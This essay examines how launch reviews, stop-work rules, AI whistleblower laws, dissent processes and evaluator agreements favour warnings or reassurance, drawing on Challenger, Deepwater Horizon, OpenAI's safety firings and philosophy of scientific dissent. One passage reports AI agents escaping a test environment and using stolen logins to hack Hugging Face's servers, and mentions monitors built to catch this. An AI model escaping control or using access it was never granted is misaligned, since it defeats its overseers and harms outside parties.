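On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would probably launch the next morning in freezing weather. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. On the coldest previous launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F, soot had leaked past some of them. That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, told NASA by telephone that the company advised against launching below that temperature.

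NASA's reviews normally required contractors to show that their equipment was ready to fly. This time NASA's managers pressed the engineers to justify a delay. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation to delay appalled him, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, disputed the reasoning behind it. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, to quantify his concerns, he didn't have the data to do so.

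Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favor of it. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers approved the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

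Boisjoly later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers had to, in a colleague's words, "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund testified that he did not realize until days later that the usual roles had switched.

The switch mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. Suppose the engineers had put the chance of a failed seal, and with it the loss of the crew, at 10%. That would be ample reason to wait if Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready, but far too little to stop the launch if it had to show that they would fail. As on the mock juries, people with the same opinion and the same freedom to state it can win or lose depending on the burden of proof.

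Caution lost its advantage that evening even though no one changed a written rule. Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the flight. But that power belonged to the company rather than its engineers, and its managers gave it up. NASA had also formally restricted launches because of earlier damage to the seals, but Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The officials who made the final decision didn't know about the waivers or the engineers' continuing objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

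An AI company could require developers to prove a system safe, and then lose the benefit of that rule in the same way. This happens if a manager asks the only member of a release panel who raised a warning to prove that someone will misuse the system, because the burden of proof then falls on that member instead of the developers.

### Power to stop but not to start

Workers in hazardous industries often have stop-work authority, a power that Boisjoly lacked. In 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people, the US government required offshore oil companies to give this authority to all personnel. Any worker can stop a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and anyone told to stop must do so at once. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger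 is over and records that decision in writing.

The rule lets workers stop a job but doesn't let them restart one they think a manager has halted needlessly, so it isn't neutral. The advantage it gives to caution is limited, though, because the worker gains only a delay and somebody else decides how long it lasts. If the person who can restart the work is also responsible for keeping it on schedule, the delay may be short.

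An AI company could likewise let anyone on its safety staff halt a release until a named officer lifts the halt in writing. But stopping isn't always the cautious choice. A crew that abandons a well halfway through sealing it can create a new danger, which is one reason the offshore rule requires an orderly stop. Halting an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave both copies unusable.

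Workers must also be willing to use the power. *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the oil spill, describes a survey of the Deepwater Horizon's crew a few weeks before the explosion. Forty-six percent of those surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The later rule promised workers freedom from reprisal, but that promise doesn't help workers who don't believe it.

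### Laws that protect particular messages

Whistleblower laws are meant to make such promises enforceable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It became law that September and took effect in January 2026.

These companies may not retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a disclosure reveals a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency requirements. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

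Under California's SB 53, employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or authorized investigators, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). But the main protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, and a California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. AI companies frequently rely on contractors to test models for dangers, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so the law leaves out some of the people best placed to find those dangers.

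The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report AI-related violations of federal law or security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths that the danger must threaten. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone in the company with the authority to act. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

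The bill is not law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it went to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Both were still proposals when that article appeared in August. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

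The table compares the two texts for an employee who has reasonable grounds, reports to someone on the approved list and, under SB 53, works on safety risks.

| What the employee reports | Protected by SB 53? | Protected by the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands | Yes | Yes, if the company hasn't responded appropriately |
| A model poses a specific danger to about ten people | Only if the company has also violated SB 53 | Yes, on the same condition |
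| Weak security could let thieves take a leading model | Only if this creates a catastrophic risk or violates SB 53 | Yes |
| The company broke some other federal law while developing AI | No, though other state laws may help | Yes |
| The company's safety rules are excessive | No | No |

Neither text therefore protects an employee who says only that the safety rules are excessive. Nor does either protect one who says that delay is causing deaths, because the federal bill covers dangers from developing, deploying or using AI, not from failing to do so.

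One of two partial exceptions is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk, which can cover exaggerations as well as denials. An employee with good reason to think that the company was deliberately overstating its models' dangers, perhaps to influence regulation, could apparently report that as a violation. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the employee couldn't use this route against a sincere overestimate.

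An employee can also present an objection to caution as a warning. If a medical chatbot's filter blocks questions about overdoses, an employee who wants it loosened could report that it endangers patients, and the federal bill might cover that report. Both texts protect particular messages, whatever the speaker thinks about AI in general.

### A process that accepts any view

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a dissent process that does not favor warnings over reassurance. Its staff can file a differing professional opinion when their judgment conflicts with a management decision, a policy or an established practice. An engineer can file one arguing that a safety requirement is too weak or that it is needlessly strict. A panel, usually of three people including one from a list the dissenter proposes, reviews the argument. A senior manager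 then decides, and the dissenter can appeal.

The process guarantees dissenters a hearing, but the existing decision stands unless they win. In 2013 Michael Peck, an NRC inspector, argued that California's Diablo Canyon plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his opinion in 2014 and then his appeal, and the plant kept running throughout. If the plant had been shut and Peck had argued for reopening it, a lost appeal would have left it closed.

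An AI company with a process like the NRC's would give a written answer both to an employee who thinks a safety test is too easy and to one who thinks it is pointless. Whistleblower laws don't protect the second employee, even though wasting testers' time on a useless test can also make the company less safe. But such a process depends on an employer willing to hear its staff disagree with it.

### Dissent at OpenAI

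In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a published letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for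 putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Twenty House Democrats then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that OpenAI had apparently checked the researchers' personal phones. It had found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

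The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI punished dissent or enforced a legitimate confidentiality rule. Either way, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking up, as the three said they feared. Because OpenAI didn't explain in detail what they had done wrong, other employees may not know which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may avoid them all.

Whistleblower law would do little to protect conversations with private evaluators or outside researchers, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists them as approved recipients. An employee who raised a point with a member of Congress would have a stronger claim under the federal bill than one who raised it with METR, even if METR could understand the evidence better.

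For disclosures that qualify, both texts shift the burden of proof to the employer once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This matters because employers can usually offer another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

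Employers can also discourage dissent without firing anyone. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the October firings as evidence that it is dangerous to let AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is more likely to meet people whose employers treated them badly than people whose warnings led to changes.

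An employer's power therefore weakens the formal advantage that warnings have, but doesn't remove it. The advantage is strongest when a court or regulator enforces it and when the employee can wait for a decision. Under the federal bill, a complaint could spend 180 days at the Labor Department before the employee could take it to court, and by then the company could have released the system the employee warned about and several successors.

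### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators depend on the company for access, though not for their jobs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

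These rights don't depend on what the evaluator concludes. METR could report that a model is more dangerous than its developer admits, or that the developer's fears are unfounded. But redactions may weaken warnings more than reassurances. A convincing warning about a biological weapon might have to describe the steps a model completed, and those details may be confidential or dangerous to publish. If an evaluator finds no serious problem, the company has less to redact, although the evaluator still needs to explain its tests.

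As with a veto, whom a delay in publishing hurts depends on what happens by default. A warning published a month after a scheduled release may come too late.

A company's choice of evaluators can also favor one side. Organizations that specialize in finding dangerous behavior probably find more of it than a group studying the harm from unnecessary refusals would. A company that gives access only to organizations looking for danger will receive more warnings, even if it lets everyone publish freely. But evaluators may hesitate to publish their harshest findings if the company can choose not to renew their access.

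### What a deliberate tilt costs

Protecting warnings encourages people to speak up when they are less sure, so it produces more false alarms. Suppose 2 of 100 planned releases are dangerous. Without protection, staff object only when they are very confident, so they stop one dangerous release and two safe ones. With protection, they stop both dangerous releases and 20 safe ones. If stopping a safe release counts as 1 unit of harm and allowing a dangerous one counts as 49, protection lowers the total harm from 51 units to 20.

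These invented numbers depend on managers continuing to take warnings seriously. If the false alarms lead them to ignore half of all warnings, they will stop 10 safe releases and miss one dangerous one, at a cost of 59, which is worse than having no protection at all. In this example, protection stops being worthwhile once managers ignore about 40% of warnings. A stop that ends after a day of checking costs much less than a month-long one, so limiting how long a false alarm can delay a release may preserve more trust than limiting who can raise one.

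Some warnings will also be strategic. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might report a danger first, so the dismissal looks like retaliation. A team might describe a rival team's product as unsafe to get more computing power. Both whistleblower texts require reasonable grounds, which should deter invented dangers. That requirement is less useful when a danger is real but small, because the employee can still choose when to raise it and how alarming to make it sound.

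Opponents of caution may stop taking part. An engineer who believes a safety rule does no good has little reason to say so on a panel that protects only warnings, especially if colleagues treat the objection as recklessness. If such engineers stay silent or leave, the panel will hear less about the harm delay causes and which tests don't work. Opponents of caution outside the company may also dismiss the panel's findings as biased, even when they are correct. The size of this effect on AI panels is unknown, and it would be hard to detect because a panel that has lost its skeptics would look unusually united.

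Supporters of deliberately favoring warnings reply that reassurance already has commercial backing. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In late October OpenAI said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the breach, they flagged the problem more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the employees' view that monitoring mattered, although monitors designed after a breach have an advantage in recognizing it.

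This reply is persuasive when a company is deciding whether to release its own product. Someone who argues for release usually has the support of the sales staff and investors, as well as a schedule that favors release, and rarely needs a law against retaliation. Extra protection for warnings may bring the two sides closer to equal influence.

The reply is weaker elsewhere. An employee of a safety nonprofit who thinks its warnings are exaggerated has no sales department for support, and may depend on donors who share the nonprofit's fears. A citizens' panel has no product to sell. Even a company can have commercial reasons to favor warnings, if it wants to look careful before a share sale or if a safety requirement would burden its rivals more. Whether extra protection for warnings corrects an imbalance or creates one therefore depends on who pays the people making the decision.

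| Feature | Direction of tilt | What reverses or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Those who want to proceed must prove safety | Toward caution | Managers ask dissenters to prove danger, or repeatedly waive the requirement |
| Any worker can stop a task, but few can restart it | Toward caution | Stopping is itself dangerous, or the person who can restart the work is under pressure to finish |
| Law protects only reports of danger or lawbreaking | Toward caution | The employee presents an excessive restriction as a danger or as a false statement about risk |
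| Dissent process accepts any professional view | None in the wording | The default helps whoever prefers the existing decision |
| Evaluators can publish any conclusion | None in the wording | The company's choice of evaluators, redactions or delays favors one side |
| Employer can dismiss dissenters | Usually toward release in a company with a product to sell | An outside body enforces protection, or the employer gains from appearing cautious |

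## The argument over equal protection for dissent against warnings

Supporters of rules that protect warnings more than reassurances argue that a missed danger does more harm than a needless delay. Philosophers disagree about whether that justifies giving less protection to people who dissent from a warning. Most of their examples come from tobacco, climate change and AIDS, where the evidence of danger is much stronger than it is for an AI catastrophe.

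### Mill's case for hearing the skeptic

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that humanity would be no more justified in silencing a lone dissenter than the dissenter would be in silencing humanity. The dissenter may be right, since people who feel certain are often wrong. More commonly, Mill thought, each side has part of the truth. Even when the dissenter is wrong, people who never have to defend a belief gradually forget the reasons for it.

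Suppose nine employees of an AI safety nonprofit think a model is too dangerous to release, and the tenth thinks they have misread the tests. If she is right, silencing her leaves the mistake uncorrected. She may be partly right, for example if the model can't design a weapon but can help someone buy the materials. If she is simply wrong, her colleagues have to recheck the results to answer her.

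Mill argued that people can dispute a belief's usefulness as well as its truth, and that the two questions are connected. His argument applies to the claim that believing a model is dangerous is useful even if false, because it makes developers careful. If the model is harmless, the belief delays whatever good the model would do, so nobody can establish that the belief is useful while forbidding critics to question its truth. Mill applied this argument to the beliefs his readers most wanted to protect, including belief in God, so it is hard to see how a consensus about AI safety could be an exception.

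Mill thought governments have to act on their best judgment even when critics disagree, as they do when they set taxes or go to war. But he also thought people are justified in acting on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it. A government could therefore pause a release while opponents go on arguing against the pause. If they failed to refute the case for it, the government would have more reason to be confident in its decision.

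On large practical questions, Mill thought the minority opinion deserved active encouragement because it represents interests that are likely to be neglected. That would help both the only person warning of danger at an AI company and the only person at a nonprofit who favors releasing a model. But an opinion that few scientists hold is hardly neglected if a rich industry backs it. Mill also wanted opposing opinions defended with "equal talent and energy", which a right to speak can't guarantee.

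### How much evidence is enough

The main argument for treating the two sides differently starts from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, use the philosopher Richard Rudner's example that we should want strong evidence before accepting that a drug has no serious side effects, but much weaker evidence before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner was discussing when to accept a scientific claim, and the threshold formula applies similar reasoning to the decision to pause a release.

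The consequences of error also affect how researchers design a test. Suppose a model gives usable weapons instructions in 5% of attempts. Ten attempts will produce no usable instructions about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and 50 attempts will produce none about 8% of the time. Whether ten attempts are enough depends partly on how bad it would be to miss the danger.

Researchers can exploit such choices. Biddle and Leuschner describe studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Ninety percent of the government-funded studies linked it to harm, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, even though scientists suspected the chemical of causing harm because it resembles estrogen.

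Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject claims. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. An AI panel that did this would have the advantage of keeping its estimate of the danger separate from its judgment of how serious a mistake would be. But its probabilities would still depend on choices somebody made in designing the tests, including the number of attempts.

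Inductive risk can justify acting on a warning with weaker evidence than a reassurance would need, but it gives no reason to stop people from offering reassurance.

### Four conditions for harmful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner go further and argue that some dissent harms science itself, because it can force researchers to answer the same poor objections over and over or frighten them away from a subject. One of their examples concerns a graph of rising temperatures by the climate scientist Michael Mann and two colleagues, which Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick attacked in 2003 and 2005. (McKitrick later co-wrote the Energy Department's 2025 climate report.) Biddle and Leuschner say the critics' statistical method threw out a real pattern as if it were noise.

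In June 2005 Joe Barton, a congressman who supported the fossil fuel industry, cited press coverage of the criticism in a letter to Mann. He demanded computer code, lists of funding sources and a detailed history of Mann's research. Mann felt threatened, hired lawyers and lost time for research and teaching.

Under Biddle and Leuschner's account, dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if all four of these conditions hold:

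1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research reduces "producer risks" by accepting larger "public risks".
4. For the most part, different people bear the two kinds of risk.

Producer risk is the risk of wrongly accepting that a product is dangerous, which mainly hurts its maker. Public risk is the risk of wrongly rejecting that claim, which mainly hurts everyone else. The third condition therefore describes research that avoids false alarms but misses more real dangers as a result.

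The list includes neither money nor motive. Biddle and Leuschner say the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting a major climate report. But they argue that wanting a particular result or wanting to be paid isn't enough to make research harmful, since both can spur good work. Motives are also hard to prove, and some climate skeptics are sincere.

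To apply the conditions to AI, suppose testers have agreed to make at least 50 attempts at each dangerous task. Most experts accept that one model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The model's developer pays for a study that makes ten attempts and reports no danger. A skeptic with no industry funding follows the accepted methods and concludes that the model's instructions would fail in a real laboratory. A campaign group disputes the accepted view that a second model is safe, using a study that counts vague answers as usable instructions.

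| Condition | Company-funded dismissal | Independent skeptic | Exaggerated warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences if the accepted view is wrongly rejected | Yes, an attack could kill many people | Yes, for the same reason | Possibly, if a needless ban delays important medical research |
| Breach of standards | Yes, ten attempts instead of 50 | No | Yes, vague answers count as successes |
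| Avoids false alarms by missing more dangers | Yes | Only if the skeptic demands unusually strong proof of danger | No, it does the reverse |
| Different parties bear the two risks | Largely: the company loses from a false alarm, the public from an attack | Largely, for the same reason | Largely: the developer and its users lose from a false alarm, the public from a missed danger |

The company's study meets all four conditions. If the company had made 50 attempts, the study would not have breached the standard, and company funding alone would not make it harmful. Testing AI for dangers is a young field with fewer settled standards than toxicology, so a breach may be hard to establish. The fourth condition also applies less clearly to AI than to tobacco, because a catastrophe could kill the company's own staff and a needless delay could hurt patients.

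The skeptic passes because of sound methods, not independence. An equally independent skeptic who made only ten attempts, sincerely believing that more were pointless, could meet all four conditions. This is a strength of the account, because careless work can mislead people no matter who paid for it.

The exaggerated warning can't meet the third condition, however bad the research behind it. The four conditions therefore aren't neutral, because they can identify harmful reassurances but not harmful warnings. Biddle and Leuschner offer them as sufficient but not necessary, so the campaign group's study may still do harm, though showing this would require a different test.

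### Can anyone apply the test reliably?

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any test can separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out their objections to the four conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS argue against the interests of companies that sell AIDS drugs, so their dissent doesn't meet the third condition. Yet 330,000 avoidable deaths resulted when South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took that dissent seriously, according to Furman's review of de Melo-Martín and Intemann's 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*. A test that misses this case is of limited use, though Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they never claimed to cover every case.

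The second condition is also a problem because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. One group of researchers can discard as noise what another regards as the signal. In another article, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) reject two other popular tests, based on whether dissenters respond to criticism and whether they share some standards with their opponents.

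Excluding people with a financial interest would be simpler, but Furman notes that it would also remove defenders of mainstream science. Paul Offit, a prominent supporter of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and a former chair of the IPCC invested in alternative energy. On an AI panel, the same rule would exclude engineers who warn about their company's products as well as those who defend them. It might also exclude safety researchers whose salaries depend on donors worried about AI.

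In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann also call attempts to suppress or discourage bad dissent "both misguided and dangerous". Nash explains their reasons in *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent* (2019). They think the underlying problem is a mistaken belief that policy has to wait for scientists to agree, and that education can correct it. They also argue that attacks on dissenters may frighten scientists who have legitimate doubts into silence, and may deprive the public of criticism it needs when an industry has manufactured the consensus.

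Biologists have already had a similar argument about invasive species. When critics questioned the field's account of these species, some biologists accused them of "denialism", a word people usually apply to those who reject climate science. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* concludes that the accusations were unfounded and threatened to stifle useful debate.

Nash replies that education about the role of consensus wouldn't be enough. Someone might support a workplace smoking ban if it was 95% certain that second-hand smoke harms non-smokers, but oppose it if the chance was below a third. That person can understand that policy doesn't require consensus and still reach the wrong decision because of false claims about the evidence. Leaving bad dissent unchallenged can also silence people, since scientists who expect harassment may avoid a topic. Leuschner agrees that critics can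 disqualify dissenters unfairly, but argues that somebody has to reveal manufactured dissent to protect public debate.

Miller tries to repair the test. In his version, dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, would distribute the risks of error unfairly, or uses unworkable standards of evidence. Standards are unworkable if they can't separate real effects from chance, or if researchers knowingly choose them to make some result nearly impossible. His example is an industry researcher who fed ladybugs genetically modified corn. Almost all the ladybugs were dead after eight days, so in the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven and declared the corn safe.

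This version can also catch exaggerated warnings. If the campaign group counts every vague answer as dangerous, no model could pass its test, and the group has ruled out a finding of safety just as the corn researcher ruled out a finding of harm.

Miller's condition about fairness is harder to apply to AI. When the two sides disagree about what the risks are, he recommends relying on whichever view is more likely to be based on knowledge. Signs of this include agreement among socially diverse experts who share basic assumptions, supported by several kinds of evidence. The view that HIV causes AIDS meets that standard, but no estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe does, because the typical estimates of superforecasters, machine learning researchers and safety leaders differ by large factors. Miller's method would therefore often give no answer to the main question that divides AI panels.

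These objections make a strong case against letting a panel use any such test to decide who may speak. They are much weaker against publishing who paid for a study and how many attempts its researchers made, which helps readers judge the study while leaving it available. Miller himself accepts that acting against bad dissent may sometimes be unwise even when a test correctly identifies it.

### When equal display helps the side with more money

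The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how companies and their allies created the appearance of scientific controversy. According to Nash, cigarette makers and researchers on their payroll spent over fifty years telling the public that smoking did not make people ill or kill them. Because sales continued by default, the companies could delay regulation by persuading people that the science was uncertain, without proving that cigarettes were safe.

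Climate dissenters also built institutions that resembled mainstream ones. Nash describes one, the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), whose name and reports imitate those of the IPCC. It had ties to the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and to fossil fuel money, and many of its authors had no record of publishing research on the topics they covered. A tool that displayed the two panels' summaries side by side would make them look like equals.

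News organizations have done something similar through false balance, which means giving two sides similar space although the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes explained it.

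The effect of a deliberation tool depends on whether it gives equal space to each side or to each study. Suppose 100 independent teams study an AI model, and 90 find a danger while ten don't. If the tool shows one statement from each side, the teams appear evenly split, which favors the smaller side whether or not it has any money. If the tool gives every study the same space, readers see the correct proportions until the developer pays for 80 more studies designed to find nothing, after which they see 90 studies that report a danger and 90 that don't.

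Manufactured doubt can also influence the majority. *Seepage* (2015) argues that outspoken public opposition led climate scientists to take positions they would otherwise have been less likely to take. If AI researchers respond to well-funded critics in the same way, even a tool that records the majority's view faithfully will record a view that the pressure has already softened.

This history is good evidence that equal display can favor whoever can afford to produce more material. It doesn't show that funding always favors dissenters. *Dissent in science* points out that pesticide manufacturers fund research supporting the mainstream view that pesticides are the best way to control pests, which makes the few scientists who question that view dissenters.

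### Can people manufacture alarm?

People can exaggerate dangers and punish those who object even when no industry is paying them. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher, testified in favor of smoke-free workplaces in more than 50 cities. But in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, he accused anti-smoking groups of using inaccurate claims to win support for bans. By his account, fellow campaigners called him a traitor and accused him of taking tobacco money, and he was expelled from a leading discussion list.

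This is one man's account of a dispute, and most of the movement's claims about smoking were true. Still, Siegel favored the same bans as the people who attacked him, so he was objecting to exaggeration, not to caution. An AI researcher who supports a pause but thinks a particular warning is false could be in the same position.

Reviewers can demand stronger evidence for reassuring results. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* that found no average decline in the number of plant species in local areas, contrary to what many conservation biologists expected. *The Science Police*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that a reviewer thought the paper's "large policy implications" raised the bar for accepting it. Raising the bar for this reason is an example of inductive risk, and it can be reasonable for a single paper.

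*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* describes how selective publication can create a false consensus across a whole field. Suppose 60 of 100 sound studies find that a kind of AI system is safe and 40 find a danger. If journals publish 90% of the alarming studies and 40% of the reassuring ones, readers will see 36 alarming studies and 24 reassuring ones. They could then wrongly conclude that most studies found a danger, even though every published result is honest.

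Governments can spread alarm too, and false information can help the side that is warning of a danger. Nash cites a 2003 study of American opinion on the Iraq war, in which 60% of respondents held at least one of three false beliefs about the war. People with such beliefs were 4.3 times as likely to support the war as people with none. Some may have believed the claims because they already favored the war, so the study doesn't prove that the errors created their support.

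Nobody has shown that manufactured alarm about AI is as common as manufactured doubt was about tobacco. But companies could have a motive to exaggerate risks to win rules that burden smaller rivals, and advocacy groups could have a motive to do so to raise money. One response would be to add a counterpart to Biddle and Leuschner's third condition, for research that accepts too many false alarms in order to avoid missing dangers. Warnings would still meet the first condition less often if needless restrictions usually do less harm than catastrophes. That advantage would then depend on the size of the harm, which people could dispute case by case, rather than on which side the dissenter took.

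### Being recorded and being weighed

Mill's argument supports a right for people on every side to have their views recorded. So does *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis*, which recommends that expert committees publish minority reports, much as US Supreme Court justices publish dissenting opinions. Useful advice inevitably includes value judgments, and the public can examine these more easily when it can see where the experts disagreed. Refusing to record a view also has a downside. *Weighing the costs*, which is about universities that refuse to host speakers, argues that excluded speakers can present themselves as victims and so increase public distrust of research.

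Dissenters can have a right to put their objections on record without having a right to a detailed reply. Nash met an astrophysicist who keeps an email folder for people claiming to have found errors in Einstein's equations, and mostly leaves the messages unread because answering them all would crowd out other work. An AI panel could give each dissenter two pages in the file and answer only new arguments. It might also have to withhold dangerous details, such as the steps of a weapons recipe, from the public version of the file.

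Protecting dissent does not give a dissenter equal weight in the decision. Mill defended the freedom to contradict an opinion, but his argument does not require a panel to treat a badly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one. The weight a claim deserves depends on the evidence for it, how independent that evidence is, and whether the research met accepted standards. The history of manufactured doubt is also a reason to give 80 studies with one sponsor and one flawed design much less weight than 80 independent findings.

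Inductive risk bears on the decision too, but a panel should count it only once. Suppose a panel stops a release when its mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe reaches 2%, a threshold that already reflects how much worse a missed catastrophe would be than a needless pause. Nine members estimate 1% and the tenth, who warns against release, estimates 8%, so the mean is 1.7% and the release proceeds. If the panel counts the warner's estimate twice because catastrophes are so harmful, the mean rises to about 2.3% and the release stops. The panel has then used the same harm both to lower the threshold and to raise the estimate. It could justify the extra weight if the warner had better evidence than her colleagues, but a defender of release with better evidence would deserve it for the same reason.
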